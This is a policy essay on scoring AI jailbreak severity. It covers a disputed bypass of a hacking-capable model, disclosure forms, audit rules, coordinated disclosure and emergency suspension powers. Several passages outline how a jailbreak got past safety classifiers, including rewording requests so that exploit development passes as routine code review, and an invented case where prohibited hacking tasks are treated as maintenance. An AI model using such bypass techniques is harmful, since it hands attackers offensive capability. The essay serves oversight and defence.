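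Scorers add the four scores to place the finding at one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. However, if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

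Scorers may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because the developer has no quick fix. They may not lower it, which prevents a developer from talking down an inconvenient result. But a developer that wanted a low level could still get one by judging the capability gain to be zero at the start.

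### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon report

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of other programs used to keep logs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds this flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak is severe. In another version, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

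The 2021 case also shows why scorers need the power to raise a level. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, even though the flaw exposed servers all over the world.

Scoring the Amazon report is harder because the two sides disagree about the facts. The table gives rough estimates from what is public.

| Axis | Public evidence | Estimate if Anthropic is right | Estimate if the officials are right |
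|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other models reproduced the results, according to Anthropic; Fox Business reported that the bypass unlocked the full abilities of the advanced model | 0 | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | A number of vulnerabilities and one exploit | Low, but above 0 | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Techzine describes a simple rewording of the request | Uncertain, probably high | Uncertain, probably high |
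| Discoverability | A trusted partner found the technique; Fox Business reported that five other companies had found a workaround | 0 or low | Middling or high |
| Level | | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

If Anthropic is right, only the first row counts, but if the officials are right, the same report belongs near the top of the scale. The scale alone could not have settled the June dispute, but it would have shown both sides that they mainly disagreed about one number. They could then have run the experiment to measure that number.

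Discoverability is uncertain even if Amazon told only the government and Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. If attackers can find a jailbreak that way, keeping it secret offers little protection. Press reports have since outlined the Amazon technique, so it would now score higher on discoverability than it did on 12 June.

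A finding can also be CJS-0 and still show that a safeguard failed. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use (useful to both attackers and defenders), low-risk dual use and benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk, and Fable 5 blocks much of it only as part of its safety margin. But Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it means to block it, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. Anthropic placed the whole bypass within the safety margin, yet the exploit in Amazon's report seems to fall outside it. Anthropic, which described the work as routine defence, might answer that a short demonstration is a normal part of repairing software. That view is reasonable, but it lets the company whose safeguard failed decide what counts as routine defence.

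### Where the scale can mislead

Measuring capability gain against current tools makes sense for a decision about one model, but it can hide a steady rise in danger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports a comparison that Anthropic ran some months after the suspension. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, built complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos did so in 56 of 410, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. A jailbreak that gave the public this ability in June would have had a large capability gain, but the same jailbreak might have scored close to zero once anyone could download GLM-5.3.

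Suspending Fable 5 at that point would not have taken GLM-5.3 away from attackers, so a low score would have been right for that decision. But scoring this way would let the least careful developer set the standard for all the others. If the same bypass worked on two developers' models, each could even excuse its own by saying that attackers already had the other.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, treats a jailbreak as more serious when it works on more vendors' models. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40 percent of a ten-point score depends on the share of tested vendors and models affected. With the programme's limits of five vendors and 31 models, a technique that works on all of them scores about 3.5 points more than an otherwise identical one that works on a single model. This makes the score a better measure of how much repair work the industry faces, but a poor guide to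 whether stopping one model would help.

A regulator could score each bypass against the tools available today, to guide decisions about a particular model, and again against the tools available on a fixed date, to track the overall danger. It should count another model as an available alternative only if that model gives the same help without a jailbreak, or if its weights are public and nobody can repair the copies. This would stop two developers from using each other's models as an excuse while both could still fix their own.

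Adding the four scores makes sense if they work like logarithms, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. If every point triples the risk, four points for capability gain and none elsewhere multiply it by 81 (3⁴), and so does one point on each axis. The two jailbreaks would then deserve the same level. But nobody has shown that a point for discoverability is worth as much as a point for capability gain, and discoverability can change overnight. If the first jailbreak produces expert-level attacks and only one trusted team knows it, a single leak would make it far more dangerous. Scorers should therefore report the four scores alongside the level, and add a second level that assumes the technique has leaked.

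The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a similar scale in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, its four axes run from zero to three and closely resemble Anthropic's. The capability gain score sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should keep an extreme gain from getting lost in the total. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it lets a model attack about as well as one without safeguards, which is what officials reportedly alleged in June. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

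Developers wrote both scales. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Anthropic also published its draft just after a dispute in which a comparison with other models helped its case. That is a reason to check the details, but the basic idea of ranking a jailbreak low if it unlocks only abilities that are already available does not depend on Anthropic. CNAS included the same idea in a proposal published on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its four criteria.

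CNAS would also score a jailbreak's depth, or whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Neither industry scale has a separate axis for depth. Depth matters because an attacker who wants an agent to break into a network needs the jailbreak to last for hours. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, says that Britain's institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to agents.

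Both industry scales cover only hacking. A comparison test would be much harder for biological weapons, because testers can run an exploit on a spare computer but cannot safely build a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work. They would have to rely on experts' opinions of how much the instructions helped. Mistakenly giving a biological jailbreak a zero would also be worse, since software companies can send out a patch within days and nobody can do that for a disease. A regulator should be slower to give a biological jailbreak a zero, and should not use a hacking scale to rate it.

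### Comparison with CVSS

Security teams already rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a class of security problem, organizations need a shared measure of severity to decide what to deal with first. CVSS's scoring rules are also published, so someone who disputes a score can point to the exact input they think is wrong.

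However, CVSS measures something different from CJS. Its base score describes how an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage could follow. *Quick Reference Cheatsheet*, a practitioner's guide, treats base scores as worst-case estimates and advises readers to refine them with information about real attacks and their own systems. Log4Shell still has a base score of 10 because an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw today would rate CJS-0 because it would give attackers no new information. Reading "CJS-0" as "harmless" would be a mistake, and the Forum warns against reading its own zero that way.

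The current version of CVSS also avoids simple addition by sorting combinations of values into groups called equivalence sets. One set, described in CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, concerns damage to connected systems. A possible threat to human safety puts a flaw in the top level of that set, whatever its other values there. CJS could similarly rate any jailbreak with the maximum capability gain at least CJS-3.

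Jailbreaks are harder to score than software flaws in two respects. A software flaw usually stays the same until someone patches it, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt in five and stop working when the developer adjusts a classifier. A score therefore has to include the date, the version of the model and its safeguards, and the success rate. The scorer also has to test other companies' models, while a CVSS analyst can usually work from a single vulnerability report.

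### Who should score, and what a score should permit

AI Frontiers objects that developers now grade jailbreaks themselves, using opaque criteria that differ between companies. A developer knows its model best and can start work within minutes, but rating a jailbreak as severe may cost it sales. Other possible graders also have conflicts of interest. The person who reports a jailbreak may want a larger bounty or work for a competitor, and a department that has already stopped a model will want the evidence to justify its decision.

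Bounties also affect how much evidence scorers have. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, notes that OpenAI's bounty programme for ChatGPT did not yet accept jailbreaks, but Anthropic's new one did. A developer that invites few reports will find it harder to tell how many people already know a technique, and may score its discoverability too low.

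CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and assess the risk. CAISI is the better choice to issue the score, because it already works with the developers and can publish more of its reasoning. The NSA could advise on what attackers already have. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June suspension. CAISI's testers should therefore record their score before the Commerce Secretary decides what to do, and the record should show any later change to it.

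The developer could give a provisional score within a day, and CAISI could repeat the tests and score the jailbreak without seeing the developer's result. If the levels differed, the two would exchange their test records and have outside experts run the disputed test. There is a precedent in software security, where NIST's National Vulnerability Database has long published its own CVSS scores beside those of vendors. But the database built up a large backlog in 2024. CAISI could avoid a backlog by scoring only jailbreaks that the developer, the reporter or another agency rated CJS-2 or higher. Any one of these ratings would be enough, so a developer could not avoid a second opinion just by scoring the jailbreak zero.

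The score also has to lead to a decision. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, and gives the example of one that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A regulator can't wait until that damage is happening. CNAS suggests that responses should grow stronger with the risk, from a patch to cutting off public access.

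A reasonable rule would leave CJS-0 and CJS-1 bypasses to the developer, allow the government to order a repair at CJS-2 and CJS-3, and reserve suspension for a CJS-4 that CAISI has reproduced. In an emergency, officials might have to suspend a model on a provisional CJS-4 before CAISI finishes its tests. The suspension should then lapse after a few days unless CAISI confirms the score.

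## What developers and governments must disclose

CAISI can confirm a severity score only if it sees the records of the tests that produced the score. Anyone who finds a fault in a model has to tell the developer, and the developer has to tell the regulator how it tested the model and how its safeguards work. A government that restricts a model must show the developer its evidence for doing so. The developer should also publish enough information for customers, researchers and legislators to judge its claims.

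According to Anthropic, the government presented its evidence only orally in June. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, but the company had to guess which written report had prompted the order. If officials were relying on a different finding, Anthropic's later comparison with other models did not address it. A one-page notice from the Commerce Department naming the report would have removed this doubt.

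### What a usable disclosure contains

To check a test result, a reader must know which model the testers used, which safeguards they left on, what they tried and how often it worked. How much detail a disclosure needs depends on who receives it.

| | Developer to public | Developer to regulator | Finder to developer | Government to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and release date | Exact build, with a log of later changes | Name, with the date and time of each test | Version and date of the government's test |
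| Safeguards active | General description | Full design, including the settings at which classifiers block | Any refusals or warnings the finder saw | Which ones testers left on and which they removed |
| Test conditions | Who tested, and with what kinds of method | Tools, time, computing budget and instructions | Full prompts and settings | Enough detail to repeat the test |
| Attempts and success rate | Totals for each published result | Results for every task, with logs | All attempts, including failures | Results for every task |
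| Comparison models | Names and results | Names, results and how much help each model got | Any the finder tried | Names and results, or a statement that nobody tested any |
| Severity score | Final score, after a repair | Provisional score and the reasons for it | An estimate, if the finder has one | CAISI's score and its date |
| Withheld material | What kind, and why | Nothing that bears on the risk | Anything held back and why, and who else knows of the fault | What kind, why, and which cleared employees may read it |

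The public gets the least detail because attackers can read whatever the developer publishes. A developer accused of a fault needs nearly all the detail, since its engineers have to reproduce the fault before they can repair it.

Developers can easily report a block rate without the number of attempts behind it. Anthropic said its new classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but not how many attempts it tested. If the technique got through once in 150 attempts, the block rate would be 99.3 percent, but a classifier that really blocked only 97 percent would do at least that well about one time in 17. If the technique got through 100 times in 15,000 attempts, the block rate would be the same, but a 97 percent classifier would almost never do that well.

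The form below describes an invented fault in an invented model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 3, hosted service, build of 2 March 2027 |
| Finder | A university laboratory, which has told only the developer and CAISI |
| Fault | A certain way of wording requests makes the classifier treat some prohibited hacking tasks as routine maintenance |
| Safeguards active | Refusal training and live classifiers on; account bans off |
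| Test conditions | Isolated network; two experienced testers; five working days |
| Attempts | 200 (ten at each of 20 tasks) |
| Success rate | 46 of 200 (23 percent); 0 of 200 with ordinary wording |
| Results by task | 46 of 60 on six tasks; 0 of 140 on the other 14 |
| Comparison models, without a jailbreak | An older Heron model, 4 of 200; a downloadable model, 3 of 200 |
| Severity score | CJS-2, provisional; CJS-3 if the technique leaks |
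| Repair | New classifier on 9 March; 1 of 200 attempts then succeeded; more false alarms during code review |
| Withheld from the public | The exact wording and the six tasks, because the technique may work on other developers' models |

The 23 percent success rate is misleading on its own. The bypass worked about three times in four on six tasks and never on the rest, so it affects fewer tasks than the average suggests but works more reliably on those. An official could read this form in a few minutes and see that the developer should repair the fault while the model stays in use.

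### Safety frameworks and system cards as legal duties

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on dangerous capabilities. It covers what the developer tests for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. A system card describes one model, including the tests the developer ran on it and the results. Developers began publishing both voluntarily, but California's SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers in January 2026. The law calls the system card a transparency report.

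| Rule | Developer publishes | Developer sends to the regulator | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; incident reports | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety framework, on terms close to California's | Incident reports | No annual audit required |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | Full framework; report on each model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
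| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Safety framework; report on each new or substantially modified model; audit summaries | Unredacted copies; quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; incident reports | Yearly audit of large developers; ongoing assessment of very large ones |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision (no bill text yet) | Adds disclosure about recursive self-improvement | Adds more kinds of incident | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |

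Under the European code, the regulator sees more than the public does. This protects sensitive material, but outsiders have to trust the European AI Office to read the reports carefully. American rules emphasize publication more, which lets anyone criticize a developer's claims but gives the developer a reason to write cautiously and vaguely.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a developer's framework to cover nine topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights. A developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish a justification. It could therefore weaken a promise on 1 May, launch a model on 2 May and publish the justification on 31 May. Congress could prevent this by requiring the justification before the next launch.

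The report on each model must include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, along with simpler facts such as the languages the model supports. It does not have to give the number of attempts, the success rates or which safeguards were on. A developer might argue that one sentence calling the risk acceptable counts as a result. The bill lets the Under Secretary set the format of these reports, so she could require the fields in the form above without new legislation. The bill already calls for a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare developers if every developer filled in the same fields.

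A developer that knowingly misled the public in one of these reports could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Developers would also have to register and name three contacts, the first responsible for answering inquiries under the Act. The contact requirement may be one of the more useful provisions, given the June argument about whether anyone at Anthropic was reachable.

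The bill makes an exception for developers that give a model to customers who must keep it confidential for security reasons. These developers can send the report to the Under Secretary and wait to publish it until a wider release. A release to a few partners, like that of Mythos 5, might qualify. The exception seems reasonable, since a detailed report on a model the public can't use would mostly interest people who want to steal it.

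Trahan's revision would require more disclosure about models that a developer keeps for itself. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build new models with few people involved, and let auditors examine it. A report due only at launch could miss this work, because the most important model might never launch. The July bill's quarterly summaries would give the regulator some warning, but they need only summarize the developer's own assessment.

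Trahan also has not yet written bill text showing how she would protect employees who report problems. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the July bill for dropping the whistleblower protections in the June draft. Anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill itself would not stop a company from firing an employee who did. Employees are often the only people who know that a system card leaves out a bad result. California's law already protects some of them, and a federal law should too.

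### Trade secrets and classified evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Publishing the exact point at which a classifier blocks a request would help people stay just below it. A rival could copy a training method, and even a list of failed attacks would save an attacker some time. The July FRONTIER Act would therefore let developers redact trade secrets, details of their safeguards and security, and anything that would endanger the public or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted material for five years and give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

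These limits depend on someone challenging excessive redactions. If a developer redacted too much of a licensed verifier's report, federal officials or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review by the Under Secretary, who would have 30 days to decide. The bill has no similar procedure for the developer's own report on a model. Independent researchers could not request a review in either case, although they may be the first to notice that a missing figure matters. The Under Secretary could accept a limited number of requests from them each year without being overwhelmed.

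Before issuing a final emergency order under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to write down the factual basis and the main reasons for it. If he had published relevant testing methods, he would also have to apply them and include the resulting technical assessment. Without published methods, he would not have to include an assessment, so the department could disclose less by not publishing any. Congress should require the Secretary to publish testing methods before he can issue a final emergency order.

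The Secretary could also issue a provisional order without any technical assessment, stating only a preliminary basis. A developer that asked for a hearing would get all the information he relied on, but its engineers need the technical part on the first day. The Secretary should attach a form like the one above to every order, including a provisional one, and mark the fields that officials cannot yet fill in. In June, the entry "Comparison models: none tested" would have been very useful to Anthropic, Congress and the officials.

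The bill's hearing provision has no exception for classified information, but an engineer without a clearance still could not read classified material. Officials should describe the fault separately from the intelligence about it. The technique, the model version and the test results can usually stay unclassified, while a classified annex covers who is trying to exploit the fault and how the government knows. Anthropic says the June report came from Amazon's researchers, so the government probably had little reason to classify the technique, though it may well have had reason to classify anything it knew about foreign military intelligence.

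Classified benchmarks are harder to deal with because a developer that receives a score without the questions cannot tell whether the model found a real weakness or the marking was wrong. The NSA could let a few of the developer's cleared employees check the marking, and release questions once it stopped using them. It could also run a public benchmark of similar tasks. If a model did far worse on the secret test than on the public one, the NSA and the developer would know where to look for a mistake. Outsiders would still have to take much of the result on trust.

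### How audits check a disclosure

An auditor can trace a figure in a system card back to the test logs, confirm that the testers used the model and safeguards the developer sold, and repeat some of the tests. The auditor also has to look for tests that the developer ran and left out, because omitting them can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a jailbreak works 5 percent of the time. A developer that makes 100 attempts has about a 12 percent chance of seeing two successes or fewer. If it runs five such series and publishes only the lowest result, the chance that it reports two or fewer rises to 47 percent.

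The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. A large developer below the very large tier could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework.

Compliance auditors would have weaker rights of access than verifiers. A developer could bar a compliance auditor from taking notes or copying documents. Any restrictions it placed on a verifier would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to report any that materially limited the work. Compliance auditors need the same protection, because they can't trace figures through thousands of test logs from memory. The bill is also inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary gets their full reports. One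 clause gives her only a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send her an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The sponsors should make clear that she gets the full version.

The bill would ban financial ties between the developer and its compliance auditor, as well as fees that depend on the findings, but the developer could still hire a friendlier auditor the following year. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to report every conceivable problem in case one proves real.

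People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few firms would accept the work, because one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But with it, verifiers' main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence, so the Under Secretary would have to be willing to revoke a licence even if the market had only two or three firms.

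Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can update a law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law. They are probably right about testing methods, although firms competing for a developer's business may compete on leniency as well as skill. But requiring developers to disclose a standard list of facts would not fix any testing method in law, and facts such as the number of attempts and the success rate will still matter when today's tests are obsolete.

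Illinois will probably be the first to try compulsory audits, since its SB 315 requires them from 2028. If Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, developers would have until July 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors. Verifiers might start even later, because the Commerce Department would first have to write licensing rules and approve applicants.

California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, which can help companies find auditors and help the public see who they are. A registry does not show that an auditor is competent, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to approve a verifier's methods and independence. Companies looking for auditors under the White House accord could start with a registry. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that chose a lenient auditor or kept the findings private would face no penalty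 under it.

Annual audits also come too late for many models. Cantwell's framework calls for independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review. These could correct a system card before customers relied on it, but they would delay the launch further. A short check of the main figures before launch, followed by a full audit later, would catch the worst errors without holding up the model for weeks.

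### Coordinated disclosure of faults

Software companies and security researchers have a tested way to handle faults, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, and to protect users, neither publishes the fault until the maker has had time to fix it. Finders usually set a deadline for publication to keep the maker from ignoring the report or putting off the fix. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45.

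The June affair departed from this pattern because Amazon's finding reached the government before Anthropic had a fix. Public accounts do not establish when Amazon first told Anthropic about the finding, or how much it shared. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). It also develops its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to compete with it. Finders should state such interests in their reports.

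Anyone who finds a serious jailbreak should send the same written report to the developer and CAISI at the same time. The developer could then start fixing it immediately, and the government would not have to rely on the developer to report it. It would also be clear later that both had received the same information.

Anthropic also departed from the usual practice by outlining the technique in its 12 June statement, before it had trained the new classifier. This did little to endanger its own users because Fable 5 was going offline, but similar techniques might have worked on models that other companies were still selling. Anthropic understandably wanted to show that the accusation was minor. It would have had less need to argue in public if it had received the evidence in writing and had a private way to respond.

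Hosted AI models suit coordinated disclosure in one respect, because the developer can update a classifier on its own servers and protect every user at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install a patch. A 90-day deadline starting on 12 June would have run until 10 September, but Anthropic had a new classifier ready by 30 June. Thirty days would probably be enough for most jailbreaks of hosted models.

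Publishing the wording of a jailbreak can help attackers even after a repair. A software patch usually removes a specific flaw, but a new classifier may only make a jailbreak less likely to work, and attackers can vary the published wording until something gets through. The developer should publish the completed form after the repair but leave out the wording, even if this makes the work harder for honest researchers to check. It could give the wording to researchers who agree to keep it private.

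A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so publishing it after the first developer's fix could leave the others exposed. Those companies need to be warned without spreading the technique too widely. The June executive order provides for an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. If the clearinghouse also covered jailbreaks, it could pass on these warnings and set a single publication date. Senator Warner has also proposed better tracking of AI security and safety incidents in the US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026).

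A repair to an open-weight model would not reach copies already downloaded, so waiting for one may achieve nothing. The finder should still tell the developer, who can improve the next version and warn companies that host the current one. CAISI can warn likely targets. The finder should publish the full method only if defenders could use it to protect themselves.

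## Orders narrower than a suspension, and how an order ends

If testers find that a jailbreak works on six hacking tasks and fails on the rest, a regulator can restrict only those six tasks until the developer repairs the fault. Lutnick's letter of 12 June contained no such order, and Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what it needed to do to restore its models.

### The range of measures

A regulator has at least eight measures to choose from, listed here roughly from lightest to heaviest.

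| Measure | What it stops | Speed | Who bears the cost | How officials can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Nothing directly | Hours to days | The developer's engineers | Compare the answers with test logs |
| Deadline to fix a fault | The named fault, once the developer repairs it | Days to weeks | The developer | Repeat the reported attack |
| Tighter classifier | The reported technique and requests that resemble it | Hours for a crude rule, days or weeks for a retrained classifier | Users whose harmless requests look similar | Repeat the attack with variations, and count false alarms |
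| One function switched off | Any misuse that needs the function | Minutes to hours | Users who rely on the function | Try to use it from an ordinary account |
| Pause on new customers | Attackers who have no account yet | Minutes | People waiting to sign up, and the developer's sales | Try to open an account |
| Access limited to vetted users | Misuse by strangers | Hours if a list exists, weeks if not | Everyone off the list | Compare access logs with the list |
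| Full suspension | All use through the developer's servers | Hours | Every customer | Send the model a request |
| Recall | All use, including copies that other companies run | Hours for hosted copies; never complete for downloaded ones | Every customer and host | Inspect the hosts' servers |

The lighter measures are usually harder to check. An official can confirm a suspension from any laptop, because the model stops answering. To confirm that a classifier blocks a jailbreak, testers have to repeat the attack hundreds of times and try variations on it. A government with few testers may suspend a model simply because it can't tell whether a milder measure has worked.

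Switching off a function works well when the fault is in a feature most people can do without for a week, such as web browsing. It suits the June bypass less well, because the code review Anthropic described is a large part of what programmers use such a model for.

A pause on new customers causes little disruption and helps most when a jailbreak has just leaked and people are opening accounts to try it, but it doesn't stop an attacker who signed up the day before. Vetting deals with that attacker but shuts out everyone who hasn't been vetted yet, and small firms and foreign hospitals are unlikely to be vetted early. Vetting can also be a permanent condition of sale for the most dangerous version of a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, was still available only to vetted partners in fields such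 as cybersecurity and life sciences.

Business customers worry most about losing a model without warning, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about shutdown orders. A regulator can reduce the harm by ordering the developer to send affected requests to an older model, as Anthropic already does when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. The customer's product then gets worse answers but keeps running, if someone has already tested it with the older model.

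### Corrective and emergency powers

European law already contains most of these steps, and two American bills contain some of them.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act, July bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A breach of the Act, or a systemic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already happened |
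| Measures | Steps to comply, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Restriction or suspension of all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown |
| How it ends | No fixed expiry | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; final orders are renewable | No expiry date and no test for lifting |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |

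Under Article 93 the Commission formally "requests" a measure, but it can fine a provider that refuses. It may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. It may ask for mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, although the general European principle of proportionality would still apply. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, too late to be used in the June dispute.

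The FRONTIER Act has the best tools for writing a narrow order. The U.S. House text lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model for particular people, uses or channels of access, and make a restriction depend on whether a specified safeguard is present. For example, an order could bar Fable 5 from reviewing code unless a certain classifier is running, and the restriction would stop applying when Anthropic turned it on. Every order would have to describe the source of the risk, set a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. If a repair could remove the danger, the order would have to describe it.

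Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer could not avoid the order by making small changes to the model and renaming it. But the order would also cover a version repaired through further training, so the developer would still need the Secretary to lift it.

None of these tools is available until a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for which the bill sets a high bar. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events". The Secretary might have argued that the June bypass met this test if officials were right that it exposed the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but he would have had no case if Anthropic was right. A jailbreak of medium severity would normally fall short of the test, even though that is the kind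 for which a compulsory repair is most needed.

The bill nearly fills this gap through the licensed verifiers who would assess very large developers. A verifier could recommend corrective action. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. A developer that failed to reply could be liable for $1 million a day, but the bill sets no express penalty for a developer that replies that it will do less than the verifier recommended. Congress could let the Under Secretary order a developer to repair a fault by a fixed date once CAISI or a verifier had confirmed the fault, with the same penalty of $1 million a day.

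The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to block a single account or pattern of use as well as shut down a whole system. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Homeland Security must also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system or disabling one capability. The company would carry out any order itself, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check by audit or inspection. These duties are sensible, especially preserving evidence. However, jailbreaks are not among the listed triggers, so an official who learned of a dangerous bypass before anyone had used it would have to wait.

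The SAFE AI Act outline also includes an emergency authority, but it has no statutory text specifying when officials could use it or for how long. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Anthropic would make the power to suspend models harder to use. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, relying on Politico, describes a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to suspend a model. The danger would have to be imminent and exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or severe injuries. The draft is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. But it would have made the June suspension almost impossible,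 so it is hardly a neutral proposal. The article describes no milder order for smaller faults.

Daily penalties might not deter a large developer. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so a $10 million daily penalty is 7 percent of its revenue and a $20 million penalty is 15 percent. If most of that revenue came from the suspended model, paying might be cheaper than obeying. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days at the higher American rate. Prison is a stronger deterrent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a person who wilfully violated an order could face up to ten years. The Kill Switch Act would excuse a trivial violation or technical defect that the company corrected within 30 days of discovering it. Thirty days is reasonable for correcting paperwork but far too long if a data centre is still running the model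 after a shutdown.

### Precedents from aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators often have to act before they understand a fault. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the roughly 171 aircraft of that type with the same kind of panel, while other 737s kept flying. The FAA did not accept Boeing's first inspection instructions and wanted results from 40 aircraft before it approved a final procedure on 24 January. Each aircraft could then return to service once it passed inspection.

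That grounding also lasted 18 days before the regulator gave airlines a way to resume flights, so the June suspension was not unusually long for a serious fault. But the FAA named the part, limited the order to aircraft that had it, and published what an airline had to do to fly again. Its rules also let an airline propose another way to achieve the same level of safety. A developer should have that option too, because its engineers may know a better repair than the one officials have in mind.

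Car regulators have already accepted software updates as repairs. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla carried out the recall by sending the cars an update, and owners kept driving. Four months later, after crashes involving updated cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. An AI regulator should also expect to check whether a fix has worked, because attackers will start looking for ways around a new classifier as soon as it goes live.

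### A mitigation order for the June facts

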